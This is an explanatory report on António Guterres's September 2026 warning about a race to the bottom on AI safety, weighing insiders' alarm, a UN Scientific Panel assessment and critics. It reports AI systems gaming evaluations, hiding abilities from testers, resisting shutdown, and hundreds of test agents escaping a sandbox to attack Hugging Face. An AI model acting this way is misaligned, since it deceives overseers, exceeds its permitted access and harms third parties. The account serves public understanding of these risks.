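# Guterres's September 2026 warning of a "race to the bottom on AI safety"

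## What Guterres said on 16 September 2026

At a press conference in New York on 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". He asked the countries with the most advanced AI to cooperate despite their rivalries. He spoke shortly before world leaders arrived for the yearly meeting of the UN General Assembly. Guterres also discussed Gaza, Ukraine and UN reform, but AI took up nearly half of his remarks, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a story by the UN's own news service, UN News, carried by Global Issues.

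### The office and the occasion

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and speaks for the organisation, but cannot make law. Most General Assembly resolutions only recommend. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the companies that build the strongest AI. The Secretary-General therefore has to rely on persuasion. In an Associated Press (AP) interview the day after the press conference, published in AsiaOne's *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026), Guterres said the office had the power to speak out on global issues and to convene the world's nations. He had no army, no intelligence service and not much money. A year earlier, he told reporters on the subject of peace talks that "we have no carrots and no sticks" (United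 Nations, *UN Secretary-General’s Press Conference*, 2025).

Guterres could also make proposals, and governments sometimes adopted them. In 2025, at his urging, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on the technology, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), which carries AP's report of the press conference. Whatever he asked for on 16 September also depended on states' agreement.

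Guterres spoke shortly before high-level week, when heads of state and government address the General Assembly each September. *United Nations General Assembly High-level Week 2026* (2026) lists the dates as 21 to 25 September. It was his last high-level week in the post, since his decade in office was due to end in December, as CNA's *Guterres enters final UN General Assembly* (2026) noted. That left him about fifteen weeks to follow up on anything he proposed. There was already a dispute over AI when he spoke. Several heads of AI companies had just called for a slowdown, and President Donald Trump had just called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax".

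### Some terms

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm can come from misuse, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, or from malfunction, as when a medical system recommends the wrong dose. It can also come from loss of control, when a system pursues something its operators never intended and they cannot correct or stop it in time.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Unlike a program that only reads X-rays, one frontier system can write software, translate a contract and plan an experiment. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these systems, so an appeal to "the frontier" is in practice an appeal to very few governments.

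An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a computer. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on its own answers, so a mistake may already have had effects by the time anyone looks. Guterres's quoted remarks of 16 September do not mention agents. They became part of his argument the following week, when the Scientific Panel issued a brief on agents and the loss of human control. He had that brief in hand when he opened the leaders' speeches on 22 September, according to another AP report, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

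### The remarks

After surveying the world's threats, Guterres said he wanted to add a few thoughts on the growing concern about AI's rapid development. *联合国秘书长警告AI风险* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), reports this opening. The fullest English account of what followed is *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

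Guterres began by saying that AI had "enormous potential" to speed up sustainable development, improve learning, strengthen health systems and help countries withstand climate change. He did not return to these benefits in the passages the press quoted, and he did not weigh them against the dangers.

Guterres then said that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding of the risks". Some of them wanted a pause, he said, and many wanted guardrails, his general word for rules and technical limits that keep AI safe, transparent and accountable. He did not vouch for the warnings, but said "we cannot afford to ignore" them, especially when they come from people at the front line of the work.

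Guterres then said that every government's "first responsibility" is the protection of "its citizens", and that AI is one of the things it must protect them from (Slodkowski 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, Reuters). Xinhua also has "citizens", while AP's paraphrase has "civilians". Guterres concluded that "national action is essential", but immediately added that "global coordination is also indispensable" because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders.

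Guterres then warned that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Xinhua prints this sentence without quotation marks, so the three adjectives may be the agency's summary, though they are specific enough that they probably follow his text closely. A pause is isolated if some developers stop while their rivals continue; in the UN News story in Global Issues, the word means a pause in only a few countries. A pause is unverifiable if outsiders cannot check whether a developer has stopped, and unevenly applied if it restricts some companies or kinds of system more than others.

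He did not reject every kind of pause. One that all the main developers joined, on equal terms and open to inspection, would have none of the three defects. He did not ask for a pause either. In his next sentence he said only that if people believe development should slow when the risks grow too great, then "we need more than good intentions". Six days later, in his farewell address to the Assembly, he went further and said that the world should "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", as quoted by Borenstein. Supporters of a slowdown prefer the term "pacing", but he spoke only of creating the conditions for it and set no date or limit.

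Guterres asked for "a shared understanding" of how to develop AI safely, securely and responsibly, and of "when increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards" or further measures to manage the risks. The second point amounts to a threshold, a level of computing power or capability at which a system must meet stronger requirements, although he did not use the word. He named no level and did not say who would decide that a system had reached it. He pointed to the Scientific Panel as the source of evidence for the discussion.

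In the same part of his remarks, Guterres warned of a race to the bottom and linked it to what he called geopolitical divides. A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standards to keep up with rivals, leaving all of them worse off. He proposed guardrails "to build trust" and make AI "safe, transparent, accountable, with human dignity at the centre".

He ended his remarks on this theme by listing "runaway artificial intelligence" among "three existential threats", alongside climate change and widening inequality. Writers on AI risk usually reserve "existential" for dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Guterres used the word more loosely, since inequality, though harmful, is not that kind of danger. In the AP interview the next day, he described inequality as a driver of instability and conflict. On a UN podcast that same month,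 *It is a gift to serve humanity*, he named only two existential threats, climate change and AI.

Guterres has used "runaway" in two senses. On the podcast he spoke of AI "running away without control", which describes a loss of control. In July 2026 he had said that AI was advancing "at runaway speed" when he opened the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum on AI for all member states. The United Nations published the official text as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The two claims need different evidence, because a technology can move too fast for regulators while every system still obeys its operators. On 16 September he did not say which he meant.

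### The answers to reporters

Guterres addressed his prepared remarks to governments in general, but under questioning he narrowed his request to the countries with "the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI". He said they should get in touch with one another, share information and agree on some common guardrails. Otherwise, he said, the race to the bottom "could lead one day to a gigantic disaster at global level". He acknowledged that geopolitical divides might get in the way. He named no country in the remarks AP quotes, but the description fits the United States and China best, and the UN News story mentions fears of an arms race between them.

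This was the most practical request he made that day, and a small one. Contact and information exchange need no treaty or new institution. Common guardrails need more, though he asked only for "some". In the AP interview a day later, he repeated the list and added that the leading countries should also set up mechanisms for transparency and, ideally, help create a "multilateral mechanism to guarantee that risks can be avoided". He did not explain how contact would lead to a guarantee, which is far more demanding.

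A reporter asked whether the coming week, with leaders from across the UN membership in town, was the perfect moment for a summit on AI. Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one properly. He said a serious international summit "makes full sense at the right moment" and that it would be "absolutely essential to have everybody on board", by which he meant governments, companies, scientists and civil society. He thus envisaged a handful of frontier powers starting talks now and a much wider gathering later, with companies included only in the second, although they build the systems. He promised that the UN would keep exploring "practical ideas and approaches" in the coming days. According to 财联社, diplomats were already telling reporters that the Security Council might take up AI during high-level week, which it did on 23 September.

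### Human oversight and the Amodei proposal

Press coverage has attached two things to the remarks that his quoted words do not contain.

Slodkowski reports that the need for "stronger oversight" would be a major focus of Guterres's talks with leaders. The phrase is Slodkowski's paraphrase and most naturally refers to governments supervising the AI industry. At the same point, the Cailian Press report in Chinese uses *jianguan*, the ordinary word for regulation. Human oversight in the stricter sense means arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. No published account quotes Guterres on that subject on 16 September. The closest he came was to demand that AI be transparent and accountable, and to use the word "runaway".

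On other dates he was explicit, mainly about weapons. UN News (2025) reported that at the Security Council in September 2025 he listed human control over the use of force among four priorities for governments and said that "humanity’s fate cannot be left to an algorithm". In his farewell address of 22 September 2026 he said that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines". At the Security Council on 24 November, he defended human control over the use of force and insisted that humans alone must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by "credible and independent oversight". Human control over force concerns a soldier's authority over a weapon, while independent oversight concerns an outside body's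 authority over a company. Neither demand settles how an engineer should supervise an agent during a task.

The other addition is AP's statement that Guterres "was referring to" a proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's name does not appear in AP's quotations from Guterres or in the accounts from Xinhua and UN News. AP also places the statement directly after Guterres's line about guardrails and trust, which has little to do with slowing down. His remark that voluntary pauses need more than good intentions fits the proposal better. AP's inference is still reasonable, because Amodei's plan was in the news that week and Guterres spoke of concerns from the front line of AI development. But the record supports only the weaker claim that he answered a debate in which Amodei was prominent. He may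 have had in mind the broader run of executives' appeals, or older calls for a pause.

### What had changed since September 2025

Guterres had given the same kind of press conference exactly one year earlier, on 16 September 2025 (United Nations, *UN / GUTERRES UNGA80 PRESSER*). AI came up only in passing then, and reporters were more interested in Gaza. He included new technologies "racing ahead without guardrails" in a list of the world's troubles, and he announced the launch of the Global Dialogue under "responsible innovation", the third of his six aims for the week. In his answers, he said the UN would invite candidates for the Scientific Panel. He also counted the Panel and the Dialogue among the UN's achievements, calling them the first global instruments for governing AI.

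The panel had issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and the Dialogue had met in Geneva the same month. With both bodies at work, Guterres no longer needed to argue for them and turned to what the leading powers should do. Unlike the year before, he criticized voluntary pauses, asked when stronger safeguards should begin, and appealed directly to the frontier countries.

Guterres had cited AI developers' alarm before. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* records him telling a briefing on misinformation in June 2023 that alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that scientists and experts were calling it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. "We must take those warnings seriously," he added. In Geneva in July 2026 he repeated that AI was spreading faster than anyone could keep up with,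 "including the people building it". At the September press conference he gave no new argument that the alarm was justified, and reported only that more builders now shared it.

### The argument in steps

In his statement to the press, Guterres left most of the links between his points unstated. The account of his argument below fills them in.

1. AI is developing faster than people's understanding of its risks. A growing number of those who build it say so, and governments cannot afford to ignore them.
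2. The first responsibility of a government is to protect its citizens, and that includes protecting them from AI.
3. AI and its risks cross borders, so no government can meet this responsibility alone.
4. Competition at the frontier can push rivals to lower their safety standards, and such a race could one day end in a global disaster.
5. Voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and uneven.
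6. Increasingly powerful systems may need stronger safeguards, and countries need a shared understanding of when.
7. Guardrails that make AI safe, transparent and accountable would build trust.

Guterres concluded that the countries with the most advanced AI should make contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails, as part of a wider international effort.

The second premise is a moral claim that hardly any government would dispute in public. The first, third and fourth are claims about the world that evidence could count against. The fourth adds the most to what Guterres said. He said that the race must not happen and that it could end terribly, but he did not explain how rivalry lowers standards or say outright that the race had begun. The fifth is a prediction about a particular kind of pause.

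The first three premises already give governments a reason to cooperate in some way, if only by sharing what they know about dangerous systems. Only the fourth shows why the rules must be *common* ones, and why the frontier powers in particular must agree on them. If competition left safety standards intact, or even raised them because customers avoid unsafe products, each country could write its own rules and lose little. The fifth premise rules out the easiest alternative, letting the companies restrain themselves. The sixth and seventh roughly outline what an agreement should contain, and any requirement of human oversight would have to come from the words "transparent" and "accountable" in the seventh.

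The listed premises do not show that rivals can do what the conclusion says they should. Guterres offered guardrails as a way to build trust, but governments that distrust each other may refuse to accept common guardrails for fear that the other side will cheat. His complaint about unverifiable pauses suggests an answer, since an agreement would need much less initial trust if each side could check the other's conduct. He did not say how the checking would work.

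## The warnings he cited and the evidence behind them

Guterres based his first premise, that AI development is outpacing people's understanding of its risks, on statements by people who build AI. Public argument about this tends to combine three separate claims: that people inside the AI companies are alarmed, that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to test and control them, and that this could end in catastrophe. Guterres spoke of a "gigantic disaster", and some researchers have warned that everyone could die. A reader can accept that the alarm is sincere and still think it mistaken, or accept that testing lags badly but expect a long series of damaging accidents rather than a catastrophe.

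He commits himself to the claim about testing and control when he refers to "understanding of the risks", which in practice means testing and control. He doesn't rely on catastrophe being a real possibility until he says where a race could lead. The insiders' alarm serves mainly as evidence for the other two claims.

### What people inside the companies said

On 8 September 2026, eight days before the press conference, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses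 people in virtually every field, and "self-improving" means that it builds its own successors. Coxon added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an AP story published by Fortune, *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc points out, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. The day after his announcement, he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors,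 but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

That seems inconsistent with his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are compatible if he thinks building this technology under such pressure is irresponsible, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. But it means he was mostly judging where things are heading, and he reported few events. The plainest thing he described from his own work was that models recognise when they are being tested and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

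Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That statement is more useful as evidence than the percentage, which is his personal estimate of something that has never happened. Few people are better placed to know whether his own department has a plan.

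On 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that AI could become an "existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked, UN News reported. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful, and he asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late. He also wanted binding rules, independent verification, and clear limits agreed among the countries that host the technology or supply its parts. Apart from safety, he objected that "a handful of men" held almost unlimited power over AI.

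Türk, who is not an insider, was passing on what companies and researchers had reported, so his speech adds no independent evidence about AI systems. But it shows that Guterres was not alone at the UN. Türk, a senior colleague, had used the word "existential" and asked for outside checks nine days before Guterres took up the subject in New York.

Guterres said the number of worried builders was growing. The most detailed account of such worry came out ten weeks after he spoke, so it could not have informed him, but it can be used to test his claim. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources also said the models had been difficult and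 perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the pretraining of one recent model to allow for more security. As Mills reports their replies, neither company denied that staff were worried.

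The word "many" gives no number, the sources are anonymous, and none of these accounts includes a survey of staff, so the growth Guterres described is an impression. It was an easy one to form that September, because within about a week of Coxon's post the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that AI development needed to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said so in a long essay. People at the front line, including some very senior ones, are clearly alarmed.

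### What the Scientific Panel found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, was the broadest assessment available to Guterres of whether testing and control have fallen behind. The Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, described the work at the launch briefing, which the United Nations transcribed. The members, who come from 37 countries, took up their posts in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half. They drew on published studies and data, with figures through May, and made no recommendations.

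Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". When 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, she said, they move toward the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. She described the contents as the minimum on which they all agreed. The report's disclaimer is slightly weaker. Members affirm broad agreement, but none had to endorse every point. This procedure makes exaggeration less likely, but it does little against an error that most specialists share. The Panel's other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, so the two assessments are not wholly independent.

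The Panel found that capabilities were rising quickly and perhaps accelerating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that an agent can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. One study that the Panel cites found this horizon doubling every four to seven months, a pace that would multiply it three- to eightfold in a year. These figures are already out of date. By November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

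Testing has not kept up, in the Panel's view, for several reasons that make one another worse:

- Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. They largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.
- A model may have met the answers to a public test during training, so that a high score reflects memory and says little about new questions.
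- Models score almost perfectly on more and more standard tests, which then cannot tell a very capable model from a still more capable one.
- Models can mislead evaluators, and may recognise when a test is under way. A model that does both could score low on a test of dangerous abilities and show those abilities later.
- Agents work through long tasks with tools and with other agents, and methods for testing that kind of behaviour are underdeveloped.

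The list raises a difficulty for the Panel's own argument, because if tests are this unreliable, the scores that show rapid progress are suspect too. Memorised answers would make progress look faster than it is, and hidden abilities would make it look slower. The November mathematics results remove part of the doubt, since nobody can memorise a proof that did not exist. But the claim that capabilities are rising "faster" than control remains partly a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed measure of control, only a list of known weaknesses, to compare with the scores and doubling times for capability.

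The Panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel also described a possible feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. The Panel's evidence on this point was mixed. On one set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel regarded those results as a lower bound on agents' abilities because models had improved since.

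The Panel was openly unsure where this would lead. It wrote in its summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before making large decisions but may get it too late to act on it. It considered the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and listed remedies such as harder tests in realistic settings, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release. The Panel therefore firmly supports Guterres on testing and control, but its support for his warning of catastrophe is weak, since it found only that it could not rule one out.

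"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), and he told governments not to wait. This is consistent with his September premise, because the Panel was most confident about how much nobody can yet measure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Days after the Panel's report came out, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises and focuses on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact the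 text, but METR stated that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Earlier accounts of the incident involved one or two agents, but METR found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They had been working out how to get past a common test of hacking ability. They were trying to do well on an evaluation by means their operators had not intended, and no one had told them to attack another company.

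OpenAI published its own report the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigators.

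The attack is better evidence for the claim about testing and control than any benchmark, because it happened on real systems and harmed a third party. The size of the error in the early accounts matters as much as the attack itself. Outsiders had the scale wrong by a factor of several hundred until investigators spent time inside the building. The Panel had described this imbalance of knowledge in general terms a few weeks earlier.

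Some critics argue that describing the agents as conspiring and scheming draws attention away from OpenAI, which they hold responsible for the agents' actions and for its own lax security and monitoring. A writer in Fortune (2026) agreed about accountability but thought more people should be extremely concerned about what the attack means for the future, and defended the human metaphors as imprecise but useful.

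If ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack, OpenAI failed to use existing knowledge. The incident would then be weaker evidence for Guterres's premise about the limits of human understanding, and would fit better with Coxon's fear that companies under pressure cut corners. Both explanations could be true, and METR counted incidents at every major company, which makes it hard to blame one careless laboratory. Under either explanation, hundreds of agents showed that they could coordinate for days toward a goal that nobody had given them.

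The incident is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because the attack, though serious, was a break-in at one company. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That is his extrapolation, and it depends on how fast both the agents and the defenders improve.

### The case against the alarm

On 14 September, two days before Guterres spoke, President Trump rejected the warnings in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and claimed that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres, to China's benefit, according to AP's account in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

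Trump used "hoax" to dismiss the possibility of catastrophe and "conspiracy" to question the sincerity of those who warn of it. In the posts that AP quotes, he gave no reason to think that AI systems are easier to control than the Panel found. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observes that Trump put AI fears in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the Russia investigation. His point about China concerns the harm from slowing down, which could be great even if the danger were real.

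His remark about guardrails does concern control, and it has some substance. The US government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, which shows that a government can stop a particular company. But officials have to know that a system is dangerous before they can decide to stop it. According to the Panel, government experts see mainly what developers choose to show them, and even a president with good judgement depends on the same information.

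Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also described the risks as overblown, and agreed with Trump during an interview that day that there was too much alarm. Huang understands the hardware very well, but he also sells it, and share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-up of data centres. Readers who discount the warnings because of the speakers' interests would have to discount Huang's view for the same reason.

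Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists without such a stake, made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI will change the world as electricity did, deeply but over decades. In their account, companies must build products on each new capability, and institutions must then reorganize their work around those products, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This delay gives people time to notice failures and correct them. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system that reasons brilliantly can do little harm unless people give it access to things that matter, and that people can restrict that access. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and favor policies that help society absorb shocks rather than policies that try to prevent one imagined disaster.

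Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the inference that catastrophe will follow, rather than the evidence that insiders are alarmed and testing is weak. The Panel partly agrees with them. It notes that electricity reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners had to redesign the factories first. The break-in at Hugging Face challenges the rest of their argument, because those agents were still under test, had not passed through any slow process of adoption, and reached systems to which nobody had given them access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people discovered the attack, investigated it and tightened their defences, as their view predicts. The remaining dispute is whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. Nobody has evidence that settles this, since both sides expect a run of survivable accidents first.

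### Who gains from alarm

Another objection questions the motives of those who warn. Fortune reported that AI companies have at times stressed the threat their products pose to humanity, and that sceptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Investors might well pay more for shares in a company if they believe its product is that powerful. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so.

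David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has made a political version of the charge, attributing the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. Basu reports that in September Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. A commercial motive involving open-source AI is plausible, because companies with closed models lose customers to models that anyone can download, and strict safety rules might burden those free rivals most.

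All of this bears only on whether insiders are sincerely alarmed and how much weight to give their word. A company with a motive to exaggerate could still be right, and its motive doesn't change how many agents METR counted. The charge of exaggeration also fits the executives better than the staff. Altman and Amodei might gain from a reputation for building powerful AI, but it is harder to see how Hubinger helped his employer by announcing that it had no plan.

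Trump mockingly raised a point that counts against the commercial explanation. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into bankruptcy. If the rules would do that, the executives were not seeking profit by asking for them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also said by mid-September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts, a costly decision if its warnings were only advertising. But both companies kept building more powerful models while they warned about them. That could be hypocrisy, but it fits equally well with the trap Coxon described, in which each company believes that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

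### What insiders' testimony is worth

Guterres gave special weight to warnings from the front line, with good reason, because outsiders cannot examine unreleased models. When staff told Mills that such models were hard to contain in internal tests, only other people at the same companies could confirm or deny it. Testimony is therefore often the first and, for a while, the only evidence available.

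Insider testimony is worth most where it describes something the speaker has seen. Coxon's statement that models recognise tests and Hubinger's about the missing plan are both of this kind, and Coxon's agrees with what the Panel concluded from published research. Outsiders can check such reports if companies give them access, and the one thorough check of 2026, METR's at OpenAI, found matters worse than the early public account. Inside access helps much less with forecasts. Someone who works on training a model knows a great deal about it but has no track record of predicting the collapse of civilisations, so a figure like "more than 10 per cent" indicates how worried an informed person is.

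Two reasonable people can hear Coxon and come away with very different levels of concern if they disagree about how strongly such testimony points to danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies a person's starting odds by how likely the testimony would be if the danger were real, divided by how likely it would be if the danger were not. For illustration, suppose someone starts by giving catastrophe a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If insiders would speak this way twice as often in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10 per cent. If they would do so ten times as often, the chance rises to about 34 per cent.

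Several things lower the ratio. Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded company, so it probably attracts people who were already worried. Its staff share colleagues, reading and habits of thought with their counterparts at OpenAI, so agreement among two dozen of them is much weaker evidence than two dozen separate observations. Anonymous sources may also be trying to win an argument inside the company by taking it to the press.

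However, a warning is more credible when it could lose the speaker money. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives, and those shares would probably fall if the public believed him and governments imposed limits. Staff who say that their employer's best product is too dangerous to sell likewise risk lowering their own pay. Courts have long given extra credit to statements that hurt the person who makes them, and the same reasoning applies here.

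On this evidence, the staff's alarm is sincere and partly well founded. They are reliable on the state of testing and control, but much less so on the odds of catastrophe. Guterres asked for little more than recognition of this when he said the world must not ignore them. Governments would lose little from the contact and exchange of information he proposed if the staff turn out to be wrong. Stopping the training of new models, which some of them demand, would be a much greater sacrifice and would need better support than their word.

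## What a race to the bottom on AI safety is, and whether one is under way

Guterres did not define "race to the bottom" in the remarks that the press quoted. In the strict sense, it happens when rivalry lowers standards and leaves every competitor worse off. A company that skips tests because its managers are careless doesn't qualify, because rivalry isn't the cause. Airlines copied one another when they stopped serving free meals, but that wasn't a race to the bottom if both they and their passengers preferred cheaper tickets. Showing that there is a race in AI therefore requires evidence that safety standards are falling, that rivalry is the reason, and that the developers would be better off if none of them had cut back.

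### From company charters to AI safety

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from a dispute over American company law. A US company can register in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. States collect fees from the companies they register, so they have a reason to write laws that attract companies. In 1933 Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, described this competition as one of laxity. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called it a "race for the bottom" and accused Delaware, the most successful state, of favouring managers over shareholders.

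Delaware had a financial motive to compete for company registrations. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that they brought in an average of 17 per cent of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. But it also describes Ralph Winter's 1977 reply, which argued that a company under a law that harms shareholders will pay more to raise money and see its share price fall, until it fails or a buyer takes it over and replaces the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose laws that investors like, and the states will race to the top. Romano, a Yale law professor, concludes from the evidence that the competition has made shareholders better off on the whole, though imperfectly, so the best-known example of a race to the bottom may not have been one.

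Winter's reply works because shareholders can take their money elsewhere when a bad law hurts them. Romano says that company law does no significant harm to outsiders, and that governments tend to do too much of whatever harms them. Unsafe AI, however, can harm outsiders. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and has no shares to sell. The international report that Bengio led also says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Markets may still reward safety where customers and investors feel the harm themselves, but Winter's argument does not cover harm to other people.

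### Capability races and arms races

In a race for capability, each developer tries to build the strongest system first, which can happen without standards falling. Two drug companies, for example, can race to market with similar vaccines while both complete every trial the regulator requires. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called this pace "breakneck". The pace alone is evidence only of a capability race.

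But speed can be dangerous even if no company lowers its safety standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that always devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety and choose only how much to spend on capability research. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent, because safety research would have more time before each new level of capability. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so the figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

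He also tried raising the standard by requiring every company to spend 25 per cent on safety. The chance of catastrophe fell to about 54 per cent, but the companies offset part of the gain by moving still more computing power into capability research. If he is right, guardrails that set safety effort without limiting the speed of development will achieve less than governments expect.

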